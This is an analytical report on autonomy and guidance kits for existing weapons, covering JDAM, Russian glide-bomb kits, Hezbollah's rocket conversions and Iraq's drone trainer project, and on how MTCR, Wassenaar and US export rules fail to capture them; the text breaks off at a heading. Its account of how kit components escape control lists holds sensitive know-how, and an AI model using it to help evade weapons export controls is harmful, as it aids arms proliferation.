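# Autonomy kits for existing weapons and vehicles, and what they mean for export controls

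## What autonomy kits add, and how export controls sort weapons

An autonomy kit consists of sensors, a computer, software and a link to the controls. Engineers add it to an existing aircraft, bomb, vehicle or drone so that the machine can do some tasks that previously needed a human. When a government buys a new long-range drone abroad, the seller needs an export licence, which officials can refuse. A government that adds a kit to an airframe it has owned since the 1970s doesn't import a complete weapon. It may import electronics, only a software file, or nothing.

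Most export rules for weapons developed around the sale of whole machines. They sort weapons by the range, payload and endurance of the platform, meaning the complete aircraft, missile, vehicle, vessel or drone. A kit has none of these properties until someone installs it.

### What is in a kit, and what it buys

The *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), describes the parts of a guidance system by function. The MTCR is a voluntary arrangement of 35 governments on exports of missiles, large drones and their parts. The Annex defines a "guidance set" as equipment that works out the vehicle's position and speed, computes corrections and sends them to the flight controls. An inertial unit tracks position without any outside signal by sensing changes in speed and orientation. Its errors grow with time, so designers usually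 add a satellite receiver, a radar altimeter or another external sensor to correct the estimate during flight, plus software that blends the readings. Newer kits add a camera and a small computer that runs an AI model to recognise or follow an object in the picture. Every kit also needs software that adapts it to a particular platform, because a fighter and a quadcopter respond to different commands.

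The *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* defines an "attachment" as something a machine does not need in order to work but which makes it more useful, such as the grass bag on a riding lawnmower. The glossary is published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). The term suits a kit that makes a bomb more accurate, but it is a poor fit for a kit that replaces a pilot, because the aircraft needs that kit to fly without one.

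Kits can remove the crew, improve accuracy, or let a weapon work without a radio link. Removing the crew lets a commander send an aircraft where he would not send a pilot, including on a one-way flight, even if the empty aircraft aims worse than the pilot did. A guidance kit for an unguided bomb, which never had a crew, increases the share of bombs that land where the user wants them. Most small attack drones already fly without anyone aboard, but an operator steers them by radio, and hills, distance or enemy jamming can cut the signal. Terminal guidance software keeps a weapon on its target in the last stretch of flight if the signal is lost, though it may do no better than a good operator when the link works.

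### What a hit costs

For weapons that the user spends in the attack, one number captures much of this. Let *P* be the price of the platform, *K* the price of the kit and *h* the hit rate, the share of launches that hit. Then

$$\text{cost per hit} = \frac{P + K}{h}$$

with *K* at zero for an unmodified weapon. If the kit raises the hit rate from $h_0$ to $h_1$, it lowers the cost per hit whenever

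$$\frac{h_1}{h_0} > \frac{P + K}{P}.$$

The left side is the kit's capability uplift, measured here as a ratio of hit rates. The right side is the factor by which the kit raises the price of each round.

In an invented example, a drone costs 500 dollars and hits its target on 20% of flights, so each hit costs 500 / 0.2 = 2,500 dollars. Adding a 200-dollar kit that raises the hit rate to 60% lowers the cost per hit to 700 / 0.6, or about 1,170 dollars. That is less than half the original figure, even though each drone costs 40% more. The kit would lower the cost per hit at any hit rate above 28%.

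A kit that costs a tenth as much as its platform breaks even if it improves the hit rate by 10%. A kit for a plain iron bomb could plausibly cost nine times as much as the bomb, and it would have to raise the hit rate more than tenfold to come out ahead. That is possible only if the bomb misses more than nine times in ten without the kit.

The uplift also depends on enemy jamming. Suppose that without jamming, the operator of the 500-dollar drone hits 50% of the time and the kit raises this to 60%. The ratio is 1.2, below the 1.4 needed to justify the kit's price, and the cost per hit rises from 1,000 dollars to about 1,170. Now suppose jamming cuts the unaided operator's hit rate to 20% but leaves the kit's at 60%. The kit then lowers the cost per hit from 2,500 dollars to about 1,170. A hit-rate claim is therefore hard to use unless it states the jamming conditions and the skill of the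 operator in the comparison.

The formula treats all hits equally, whatever the damage, and omits the operator's time. It also fits reusable aircraft poorly and has no term for a pilot's life, which is the main saving from a kit that removes the crew.

The calculation needs one more adjustment for held stock, the hardware that a state or group already owns. The owner has already paid for those platforms, so their price is a sunk cost and the kit is almost the whole price of the improved weapon. Suppose 1,000 of the hypothetical drones are in storage. Unmodified, they yield 200 hits. With 1,000 kits, which cost 200,000 dollars in total, they yield 600. The 400 extra hits cost 500 dollars each, which is $K / (h_1 - h_0)$. Getting the same 400 hits from more unmodified drones would mean buying 2,000 of them for a million dollars.

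An export official would see the first purchase as a modest order for electronics and the second as 2,000 complete weapons. If the weapons come from abroad, the exporting government can review all of them before allowing the export. New licensing decisions cannot affect the drones already in the warehouse.

### Lists, thresholds and the crewed-aircraft exclusion

Governments control exports in two basic ways. Under a list-based control, an exporter needs a licence for any item that matches a description on a published list. An end-use control depends on the customer or the purpose, and can apply to items that are not on any list. A platform-based control is a list-based control that describes a complete system by its range, payload or endurance.

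The MTCR is the purest example of platform thresholds. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in 1987, according to the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Annex Handbook* (2017). It has no secretariat. Its partners, which include Russia, decide by consensus, and each government issues or refuses its own licences. Category I, the strictest class, consists chiefly of complete rockets and drones that can deliver at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and their major subsystems. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, partners apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of these items and do not authorise exports of the factories that make them. Governments judge Category II exports case by case. This category contains complete drones and rockets that reach 300 km with a smaller payload, some other drones, and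 a long list of engines, sensors, materials and software.

These are political commitments, and partners interpret them differently. Since 2025, the United States has reviewed drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). China is not a partner, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

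The regime exists to limit the spread of delivery systems for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its guidelines define those systems as "other than manned aircraft". The phrase was already in the U.S. government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993), and the 1996 annex set the same threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. Under the current annex, governments may also allow exports of jet engines, flight-control systems and avionics as part of a crewed aircraft, or in quantities that suit its spare-parts needs, even where the same items would be controlled as drone parts. This exclusion is meant to keep old air fleets flying, but it also keeps them available for conversion.

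These definitions treat the three gains differently. Removing the crew changes the platform's class. An old fighter that can carry 500 kg for 300 km is outside the regime with a pilot aboard, but falls into Category I once it flies without one. Better accuracy doesn't change the class, because the test for a complete drone uses only range and payload. Removing the radio link doesn't change it either, because the partners measure range as the one-way distance on full fuel and expressly disregard any limit that a data link imposes. A drone with fuel for 350 km and a radio that reaches 40 km already counts as a 350 km drone. A kit that frees it from the radio multiplies its practical reach almost ninefold but doesn't change its legal range.

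The annex does cover some kits directly. A guidance set is itself a Category I item if it is usable in a Category I system and can hold the error to 3.33% of the range, which means landing half the shots within 10 km of a target 300 km away. That threshold is meant for nuclear warheads, and almost any modern satellite-guided kit is far more accurate, so a kit's classification depends almost entirely on whether it is "usable in" a Category I system. Sets designed for crewed aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 km can drop to Category II if the exporter supplies end-use statements and keeps to suitable quantities. A module that only follows a target in a camera picture fits the definition poorly, since it need not compute the vehicle's position. The partners also anticipated conversion, and notes in the annex extend control to software and flight-control equipment for turning a crewed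 aircraft into a Category I drone. The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists contain a separate conversion clause that covers a wider set of aircraft.

The terms of the original sale sometimes bind the owner. When an MTCR item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the guidelines require the buyer's government to promise that it will not modify the item without the seller's consent. A crewed fighter is not an MTCR item, so its buyer made no such promise under the regime. American law restricts how foreign owners may use US-made arms and to whom they may transfer them, but those restrictions do little to control a Soviet-pattern airframe or a drone from a hobby shop.

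Wassenaar is the broader arrangement and covers conventional arms. It was founded in 1996, meets in Vienna and has 42 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine but not China. Its members keep a munitions list and a list of dual-use goods, and revise both continually. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records changes to the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, among others, and the removal of some temperature sensors that members no longer consider militarily significant. Like the MTCR, the arrangement takes effect through national law. The European Union, for example, requires authorisation to export anything on its own dual-use list, and in September 2026 the European Commission brought that list into line with the 2025 Wassenaar decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech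 goods with military potential* (2026).

Governments can control kit parts as well as complete platforms. China's revised drone controls, which took effect on 18 November 2026, require a licence for certain complete drones and for autopilots "specially designed for unmanned aircraft", according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). How many autopilots this covers depends on what "specially designed" means.

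### Two American lists and one legal test

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of items on the US Munitions List, and BIS, part of the Commerce Department, licenses most of the rest using the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the Commerce list has a code, such as 9A610 for military aircraft and parts not sensitive enough for the Munitions List. Items under BIS's authority that match no entry are labelled EAR99 and can go to most destinations without a licence. The State Department licenses most complete systems in the two MTCR categories, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. BIS is more likely to license the electronics that go into a kit, so a platform and the kit added to it can fall under different departments and different rules.

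An exporter checks the munitions list first, then the military entries on the Commerce list, then everything else. BIS warns in its *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) that one part may need the "specially designed" analysis three times. The analysis has two steps, which BIS calls catch and release.

BIS defines "specially designed" broadly. An item qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. A part, attachment or piece of software also qualifies if it is for use in or with something that the control lists describe. Taken alone, the second test would cover nearly every component of a military aircraft.

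The release then excludes most ordinary parts. A part is released if its function, performance, form and fit match those of a part already in production for an uncontrolled product. It is also released if its maker developed it for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or as a general-purpose item with no particular product in mind. When a release depends on the maker's intention, the exporter must hold documents from the time of development that prove it. The State Department's version, *§ 120.41 Specially designed* in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), follows nearly the same pattern.

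An item is not specially designed for a harmful purpose just because it could serve that purpose. BIS gives the example of a garage-door opener, which sends a coded signal that someone could use to set off an explosive charge. The opener is not specially designed for detonation because its short range and simple coding fall short of what detonation equipment normally needs.

The test applies to each part of an autonomy kit separately. It does not catch the small computer, which is a general-purpose product, or an ordinary camera, but it does catch software written to operate the controls of one military aircraft. If the kit is for a consumer drone that no control list entry describes, the second limb of the catch does not apply. Even a part first developed for a military programme can be released. BIS states that the part's original purpose no longer matters once the same part is in production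 for an uncontrolled product. An autopilot developed for a military drone and later sold in a crop-spraying drone could be released this way, provided that the crop sprayer is uncontrolled and the two autopilots are equivalent.

The MTCR annex shows other ways to word a control. Its definition of "specially designed" is narrower than the American one, covering only parts that have no other function or use. "Designed or modified" covers parts made fit for a purpose, even if they also serve others. "Usable in" covers anything suitable, even if it was never adapted for the purpose, including general-purpose electronics. A control on kits that used "specially designed" in this sense would miss most of them, while one that used "usable in" would require licences for ordinary electronics. Entries that set a performance figure, such as a gyroscope's maximum drift, avoid this problem because they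 do not depend on the maker's purpose. But a short-range attack drone can often manage with a worse gyroscope than the list describes. The MTCR partners also do not control software in the public domain, whatever a buyer later does with it.

### Controls on the buyer and the purpose

End-use controls are meant to cover items that the control lists miss. The main American rule for missiles and drones, the eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, requires a licence for any item within BIS's authority, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will be used to develop, produce, operate or maintain a drone with a range of at least 300 km in a country on the US list of missile concerns. The same applies anywhere in the world, at any range, if the drone is to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, except for the nuclear programmes of NATO's recognised nuclear powers. An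 exporter also needs a licence if he knows that an item is for a drone in a listed country but cannot find out the drone's range. BIS can also notify a company that a particular sale requires a licence.

This rule comes closer to covering kits than any list entry based on range and payload, because it applies to the computer and the camera as well as the finished machine. But it still depends on the platform meeting a threshold. If the exporter knows that the buyer's attack drones fly only 20 km and carry ordinary explosives, this rule does not apply, though others may. When BIS loosened its list entries for short-endurance drones in August 2026, it kept its separate controls on military end uses and end users for those drones.

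The larger weakness of end-use controls is that they depend on what the exporter knows. The exporter of a general-purpose computer usually sells to a distributor and may never learn where the computer went. The law treats a seller who deliberately avoids finding out as if he knew, but a seller three resales away from the workshop often doesn't know. List-based controls only require the exporter to check the item against the list, but they handle kits worst.

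To test a kit against export controls, someone has to establish which of its parts crossed a border, whether a list entry described those parts at the time, and whether anyone in the sale knew their purpose. If no part crossed a border, no entry described the parts, and nobody knew their purpose, a rule written for platforms can cover the kit only by treating the modified weapon as a new one, which its owner already has by then.

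## Guidance kits for unguided bombs and rockets

Air forces were fitting laser-guidance kits to ordinary bombs by the Vietnam War, and satellite-guided kits followed in the late 1990s. Decades of tests, budgets and wars have left better records of these kits than of any newer retrofit. To use a satellite-guided kit, a person picks a point on the ground, someone loads its coordinates, and the kit steers the weapon there. The kit cannot detect what is at that point. *The JDAM Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) recounts that in 1999 American B-2 bombers put five such bombs into the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken its location for that of an arms agency. The kits had steered correctly to the coordinates they were given. Steering to fixed coordinates involves much less autonomy than choosing a target, and less than the target-tracking software on newer attack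 drones, which follows an object in a camera picture.

### The American kit

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail section that replaces the plain tail of an American general-purpose bomb. It holds an inertial unit, a GPS receiver and movable fins. The US Air Force wanted it because of the 1991 Gulf War. American aircraft dropped about 250,000 munitions in that war, of which about 210,000 were unguided and landed, on average, roughly 200 feet (60 metres) from the target. Laser-guided bombs caused three quarters of the destruction, but they cost more, needed clear weather and did not fit every aircraft.

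The Air Force's chief of staff set a ceiling of 40,000 dollars per kit. McDonnell Douglas, later part of Boeing, won the contract in 1995 at 18,000 dollars per kit, helped by permission to use some off-the-shelf parts. The price has since risen. A US Navy budget exhibit for fiscal 2024, which Forecast International reproduces, lists 1,464 kits for 73.7 million dollars, or about 50,000 each, though such a budget line can include more than the tail kit.

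Published accuracy figures vary by source and date. They are usually given as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half the bombs land. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* fact sheet gives a CEP of 5 metres or less with GPS, and 30 metres or less on the inertial unit alone for flights of up to 100 seconds. More than 450 test drops in 1998 and 1999 had a CEP of 9.6 metres. Boeing's *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)* (2015), a sales brochure, claims under 1.7 metres. These figures all measure how closely the kit hits the coordinates it was given. By 2006 the programme's chief engineer thought that errors in the coordinates had become the limiting factor.

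If misses scatter evenly around the aim point, a standard formula turns CEP into the chance of landing within a distance *r* of it:

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{(r/\text{CEP})^2}$$

If *r* is 10 metres, roughly the size of a house, an unguided bomb with a CEP of 60 metres lands within *r* of its target about 2% of the time. A JDAM does so 94% of the time with GPS and about 7% without it. The kit therefore improves the hit rate nearly fiftyfold with GPS but only fourfold without it. Under the cost-per-hit formula, a kit priced at nine times its bomb must improve the hit rate tenfold to pay for itself, which this kit does only with GPS. The comparison somewhat overstates the kit's advantage, because it uses a wartime average for the old bombs and a specification for the new ones, and because a large bomb can wreck a soft target from well beyond 10 metres. Combat results still support a large improvement.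 After-action reports from the 1999 Kosovo campaign credited 98% of 652 JDAMs with hitting their targets, though the air force that dropped them also wrote the reports.

The U.S. Air Force ran short of guidance kits rather than bombs. During the Kosovo campaign, the head of Air Combat Command warned that kits might run out before the next delivery, and nine weeks of bombing in Afghanistan in 2001 used up about half the Air Force's inventory. Boeing then expanded production to 165 kits a day, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *JDAM December 2017 SAR* (2018), an official report to Congress. By May 2024 it had built more than 500,000, according to DefenseMirror's *Boeing Gets $7.5B Contract for JDAM Tail Kits* (2024).

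The basic kit hardly changes a bomb's range, which stays at about 15 miles (24 km). A newer version, JDAM Long Range, adds propulsion and carries a 500-pound-class payload (about 226 kg) more than 300 nautical miles (555 km), according to Bishop (2026), in *JDAM Long Range enters initial production*. It first flew in April 2026, and by August Boeing had a $75 million award to start production. The bomb inside is an ordinary one that would not be on any missile control list. But the MTCR counts cruise missiles as unmanned aerial vehicles, so if officials class the new weapon as one, it exceeds the regime's 300 km range threshold while staying under the 500 kg payload that would put it in Category I.

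### Russia's glide kits

Russia's kit, the UMPK (a Russian abbreviation for "unified gliding and correction module"), adds folding wings and satellite and inertial guidance to Soviet-era FAB bombs. *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine* (Zanier and Anderson, 2025) puts the kit's price at around 20,000 dollars and its typical range at 60 to 70 km. Aircraft usually release the bombs 35 to 50 km behind the front line, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. The main advantage is that crews can drop bombs of half a tonne or more without flying close to the target, where they would often lose the aircraft.

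The range of Russia's glide bombs keeps growing. Vadym Skibitskyi, a deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said in October 2025 that Russia had tested new versions that reach 150 to 200 km (Long War Journal, *Russia deploys new, longer-range bombs in war against Ukraine*, 2025). In August 2026, bombs hit the city of Pavlohrad, more than 150 km from where the aircraft had probably released them (Aris, *Russia's glide bombs now reach 150km, and Ukraine still has no answer*, 2026). Videos that the Russian defence ministry released in July 2026 show a longer kit body with room for a small jet engine (The Aviationist, 2026).

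Estimates of Russian production are much less reliable than the American ones, because Russia keeps its output secret and nearly every figure comes from Ukraine. Skibitskyi told Reuters that Russia planned to make up to 120,000 glide bombs in 2025, including converted old munitions, but Reuters could not verify the number (NDTV, *Russia Plans To Make 120,000 'Cheap And Devastating' Glide Bombs*, 2025). The Center for Defense Reforms, a think tank in Kyiv, found that in 2025 a central purchasing company obtained nearly 278,000 servo drives, the small motors that move a bomb's control surfaces. At two per bomb, that is enough for about 139,000 bombs (Rushton, *Russia significantly expands glide-bomb production, research shows*, 2026).

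Russia launched far fewer glide bombs than its supply of servo drives would have allowed. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025) reports that United24, a Ukrainian government fundraising initiative, counted just over 60,000 launches in 2025. Either Russia was building up a large reserve, or many of the servo drives went to spares, rejects or stock for the next year. Launches are the safer guide to how many kits Russia built, because the parts show only how many it could have built. By either measure, the UMPK is a mass weapon, with at least tens of thousands produced a year.

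No one has published a reliable CEP for the UMPK. Ukrainian jammers block the satellite signal, and the inertial unit then drifts. To counter the jamming, Russia uses an antenna called Kometa, which combines the signals from several small receiving elements to suppress signals from the directions of the jammers. Antennas with more elements can block more jammers. Those on Russian bombs had four elements in early versions, eight by March 2024 and twelve by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence reports mass production of sixteen-element versions.

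Drozdova (2026), in *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів*, tried to measure the accuracy of Russian guided bombs for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty.org.ua by counting craters in satellite images. Soldiers tend to shelter in tree lines and villages, so bombs that land in open fields have probably missed. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) gives the figures in English. In one image from June 2025, near Selydove, 285 of 704 craters lay outside fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected from random scatter. Near Huliaipole, between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

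That may be a big improvement, but the ratio depends on how much of the area is field. Near Selydove, 31% of the land was something else, so even perfect bombing could not have pushed the ratio above 3.2. If some bombs land where the crew wants them, outside the fields, and the rest fall at random, the 2025 count implies that only about 14% were on target. This is a rough lower bound, since a bomb that misses a tree line by 20 metres lands in a field and can still kill. For Huliaipole, if a quarter of the area was not field, a ratio of 2 means that a third of the bombs were on target and a ratio of 3.5 means more than 80%. If only a tenth was not field, the same ratios mean 11% and 28%, and the lower figure is no better than in 2025. Drozdova also cautions that nobody outside the Russian air force knows the aim points. The ratio fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukrainian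 jamming had started to catch up.

*Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* (bne IntelliNews, August 2026) argues that Russia relies less on accuracy than on volume and on warheads hundreds of times heavier than a small drone's. It cites open-source analysts who dismiss official Russian accuracy figures as invented. On reliability, the Russian outlet Astra counted 165 glide bombs that fell on Russia or on occupied territory in 2024, 143 in 2025 and 25 in the first months of 2026, according to Odessa Journal (2026). The 2025 count is about a quarter of one percent of 60,000 launches, although Astra can only count bombs that somebody reports.

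### Hezbollah's converted rockets

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supplies, held an estimated 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles before its war with Israel in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all were unguided, and most were short-range. The conversion project concerned the larger ones, above all the Zelzal-2, an Iranian rocket with a range of about 200 km and a warhead of about 600 kg. An unguided rocket of that size can land a kilometre or more from its aim point. Iran had already shown that the Zelzal could be fitted with guidance when it developed the rocket into the Fateh-110 missile, which has steering fins and a navigation unit.

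Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly in September 2018 that the converted weapons would strike within 10 metres of their targets. Neither side has published test data, and the price of an Iranian kit has not been established. Factory-built Iranian missiles of the Fateh family hit individual buildings at al-Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, so accuracy within tens of metres is plausible for a good conversion, though one done in a Lebanese workshop might be less accurate.

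The best account of how the kits got from Iran to Lebanon is the one Israel's military released in August 2019. According to that account, Iran first tried to send complete precision missiles through Syria between 2013 and 2015, but Israeli air strikes stopped most of them. From 2016 Iran instead sent guidance components for technicians to fit to rockets already in Lebanon. The parts travelled by road across the Syrian border, on civilian flights to Beirut's airport and by sea to its port. Israel named several suspected conversion sites, some of which Hezbollah and the Lebanese government disputed. A few days after Netanyahu pointed to suspected sites in a 2018 speech, Lebanon's foreign minister took ambassadors to see them, but the visit did little to settle whether the claims were true.

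Nobody outside Israel and Hezbollah knows how many rockets Hezbollah converted. Israel said in 2019 that the group did not yet have an industrial production line. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said in late 2020 that the group's precision arsenal had doubled within a year, and in 2022 that it could convert rockets by the thousand. Israeli estimates from the years before the war were mostly in the dozens or low hundreds. Both sides had reasons to distort the numbers, since Nasrallah wanted to deter Israel and Israel wanted support for its strikes. When the war widened in September 2024, Hezbollah fired only a few missiles that it described as precision weapons at central Israel. It may have had a small stock, or a larger one that Israel bombed before Hezbollah could use it.

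Israel's campaign set back Iran's efforts to arm Hezbollah. Israel's military chief said in early 2019 that the air force had struck thousands of targets in Syria, and in September 2024 Israeli commandos destroyed an underground missile plant near Masyaf in western Syria, which Israel said Iran had built to supply Hezbollah. After Syria's government fell that December, Hezbollah's new leader, Naim Qassem, acknowledged that the group had lost its supply route through the country. But the strikes had also pushed Iran toward sending guidance kits instead of whole rockets. A Zelzal rocket is more than eight metres long and weighs over three tonnes, while the parts that guide it can travel in an aircraft's hold with the luggage.

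### The MTCR guidance-set rule and a 200 km rocket

As written, the MTCR annex covers this kind of equipment through its entry for guidance sets that are usable in Category I systems and accurate to 3.33% of range or better. Applying that entry to a Zelzal-class rocket takes a few steps.

The rocket can carry 500 kg but flies only 200 km. Category I and the Category II entry for complete rockets both require a range of at least 300 km, so it meets neither. Partners must also consider whether it could fly further with a warhead lighter than its current 600 kg. Unless that would take it to 300 km, the annex does not list the complete rocket.

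The accuracy test for the guidance set is almost useless here, because even an unguided rocket can pass it. The threshold is 3.33% of range, which is 6.7 km at 200 km. An unguided rocket that misses by 2 km at that range has an error of only 1%. A kit that lands rockets within 100 metres is nearly seventy times more accurate than the threshold requires.

The remaining question is whether a set built for this rocket could work in a Category I missile. If it could not, the guidance-set entry does not apply, and any control has to come from the entries for individual gyroscopes, receivers and navigation systems. If it could, the MTCR annex's concession for sets designed for missiles with a range under 300 km lowers the set to Category II but does not fully exempt it. The exporter still needs end-use statements and has to keep to quantities that suit the short-range missile. Software modified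 to bring a set up to the accuracy threshold is treated the same way, so a government could in principle stop an upgrade sent as a file.

The quantity limit is the rule's strongest constraint, but it allows more kits for a country with more unguided weapons to convert. An order for 1,000 guidance sets looks suspicious from a country with 50 short-range rockets but proportionate from one with several thousand old rockets in storage.

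So the entry would let officials question or refuse a partner-state company's sale of finished guidance sets to Iran or to a front company in Beirut. It would restrict some other retrofits more tightly. Gormley and Speier (2003), in *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles*, pointed out that old Chinese HY-2 and HY-4 anti-ship missiles, which Iran had bought, could be converted into land-attack missiles with ranges of at least 500 to 700 km. If a converted missile still carried 500 kg, a guidance set designed for it would get no downgrade, and partners would presume that its export should be denied.

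The rule did not restrict Iran's transfer of kits to Lebanon, because Iran is not an MTCR partner. Even a binding ban may fail to stop such transfers. UN Security Council Resolution 1701, passed in 2006, forbids countries to supply arms in Lebanon without the government's consent, but Iran sent the kits anyway. The rule also doesn't cover Russia's glide kits. Russia is a partner, but it makes the kits for its own air force, and the MTCR governs transfers between countries.

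### The case for intercepting kits

Supporters of controls can reply that Hezbollah's project still went slowly. If Israeli estimates are roughly right, the group had converted at most a few percent of its arsenal after about eight years, even with Iranian money and engineers. Anyone who has to import kits depends on couriers, border crossings and a few trained technicians, and opponents can stop the project by targeting any of these. Conversion also needs fixed workshops, which an air force can bomb.

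Intercepting shipments helps mainly by reducing the number of kits that arrive, because raising their price hardly helps. Suppose, for illustration, that a kit costs 20,000 dollars and nine in ten are intercepted. Each kit that arrives has then cost the sender 200,000 dollars. The sender may well carry on, since that equals Gormley and Speier's 2003 figure for a land-attack cruise missile. But only 100 of every 1,000 kits shipped are installed, which matters a great deal to a defender with a limited supply of interceptor missiles.

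The example is weak because export licensing played little part in it. Israel used intelligence, air strikes and commandos against targets in a neighbour's territory, at the risk of war. Few governments could do the same, and customs officers searching for a few kilograms of electronics are far less likely to succeed. Licensing can help by making components traceable, so that authorities who intercept a kit can find out who sold the receiver inside it.

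When a state builds its own guidance kits, export controls can only target the parts. In October 2026, Ukrainian intelligence listed 37 foreign components in the Kometa antenna module, 28 of them American. Eight of the 20 companies that the Center for Defense Reforms linked to glide-bomb production were under any Western sanctions or export restrictions. The main supplier of the servo drives, the Russian firm CED Sail, was not. Sanctions might cut CED Sail off from imported parts, but the bombs its motors steer are already in Russian depots.

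## Kits that remove the crew, and the export rule written for them

In the 1990s Iraqi engineers tried to turn the L-29, a Czech two-seat training jet, into a drone. Their kit had to do a pilot's whole job in an aircraft designed to be flown with a stick and pedals, whereas a glide-bomb kit only has to steer a falling bomb. Gormley and Speier put the converted jet's range at more than 600 km "in theory", and Western governments feared that Iraq would use it to spray chemical or biological agents.

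Iraq's L-29 conversion never worked well. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had first failed to convert a MiG-21 fighter and then turned to the L-29. The engineers flew L-29s without a pilot, but they steered by radio from the ground, which kept the aircraft within a small part of its theoretical range. Iraq gave up the project around 2001. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had dropped the L-29 for a home-grown drone that had flown 500 km around a test circuit. Gormley and Speier noted that flying laps of a circuit shows how much fuel a drone carries, but not that it can navigate that distance on its own.

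The Security Council's 1991 ceasefire terms did not clearly forbid Iraq from turning trainer aircraft into drones. They banned its longer-range ballistic missiles but left out drones and cruise missiles, and the Council did not fully correct the omission until Resolution 1441, nearly twelve years later. Iraq already owned the trainers but lacked a flight-control system good enough to replace the pilot. Under sanctions it had to improvise one, and it failed. A buyer who could order a finished system would have avoided that step.

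### The loophole argument of 2003

Gormley and Speier argued that such systems were already for sale. The MTCR covered complete long-range drones, but aerospace firms could freely sell flight-management systems made to turn small crewed aircraft, including home-built ones, into armed, self-navigating drones. Satellite navigation, high-resolution satellite images and digital maps, which were also needed, had become ordinary commercial products during the 1990s.

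Light aircraft also had advantages for an attacker that a range threshold does not account for. They can take off from rough ground close to the target, so a defender learns little by drawing range circles around a hostile country. They are also slow, and some expensive air-defence radars of the time were designed to filter out slow objects near the ground to avoid overloading their displays.

Gormley and Speier estimated that a converted kit-built aircraft cost about 50,000 dollars and a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor 2 to 5 million. A defender who fires one interceptor at each aircraft therefore spends 40 to 100 times as much as the attacker.

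That ratio holds only if the defender has nothing cheaper to fire. This was a fair assumption about American forces in 2003, whose defences against ballistic and cruise missiles relied on the same costly interceptors. But a propeller aircraft flying at 150 km/h is also vulnerable to guns and helicopters, and Ukraine now shoots down slow drones with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. The target's value also matters, since a commander will spend 5 million dollars to save a refinery worth hundreds of millions.

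The evidence that anyone wanted such weapons was thinner. Gormley and Speier cited a count of 43 cases, involving 14 terrorist groups, of remote-controlled delivery systems. The count included systems that groups had only threatened to use or had worked on, as well as those they had used, so it is weak evidence of how many groups could have built one. Their other example was Bruce Simpson, a New Zealand engineer who was documenting his attempt to build a small cruise missile in his garage for under 5,000 dollars. When they wrote, he had only obtained parts and designed the airframe. If he was right about how easy it was, his example also weakened the case for controlling professional kits, because a determined builder could do without one.

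The weapon they described appeared about twenty years later. In April 2024 Ukraine attacked a drone factory site at Yelabuga in Russia, more than 1,100 km from Ukrainian territory, with converted light aircraft, apparently Aeroprakt A-22s. The A-22 is a two-seat sport aircraft built in Kyiv. Ukraine has its own aircraft industry, and it imported neither the airframe nor the finished weapon.

### Nearly four years from proposal to law

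In January 2003 the United States proposed that Wassenaar members control kits for making a "poor man's" drone, as an anti-terrorism measure. The new entry would have covered equipment and systems "designed to convert manned civil aircraft into Unmanned Aerial Vehicles". Wassenaar suited the proposal better than the MTCR did, because Wassenaar's existing drone entry had no 300 km range threshold. That entry covered any drone, apart from model aircraft, that could navigate by itself or fly beyond its operator's sight. But the existing entry was due to lapse in December 2004 unless every member agreed to renew it.

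The Wassenaar Arrangement's members controlled complete drones before they controlled the kits. The drone entry in the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2005), dated June of that year, covers only complete aircraft. At their plenary meeting on 13 and 14 December 2005, the members rewrote the entry to include associated systems, equipment and components, according to the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2005). They also adopted a new definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle and a new control on software for using one. The United States put the changes into force on 7 September 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2005 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2006), three years and eight months after making its proposal.

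The wording now in force is narrower than the American draft in one respect and broader in another. The draft required equipment only to be "designed" for conversion and applied the narrower phrase "specially designed" to its components. The present clause applies "specially designed" to both. The draft also covered only civil aircraft, while the present clause covers crewed aircraft and airships without mentioning who uses them.

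Adoption also meant less than it would have under the MTCR, because the Wassenaar Arrangement has no presumption of denial. Members agree to review exports and to tell one another about certain sales and refusals, and in 2003 drone hardware was in the tier with the lightest reporting duties. A member can therefore license the sale of a conversion kit and stay within the arrangement.

### What the clause covers

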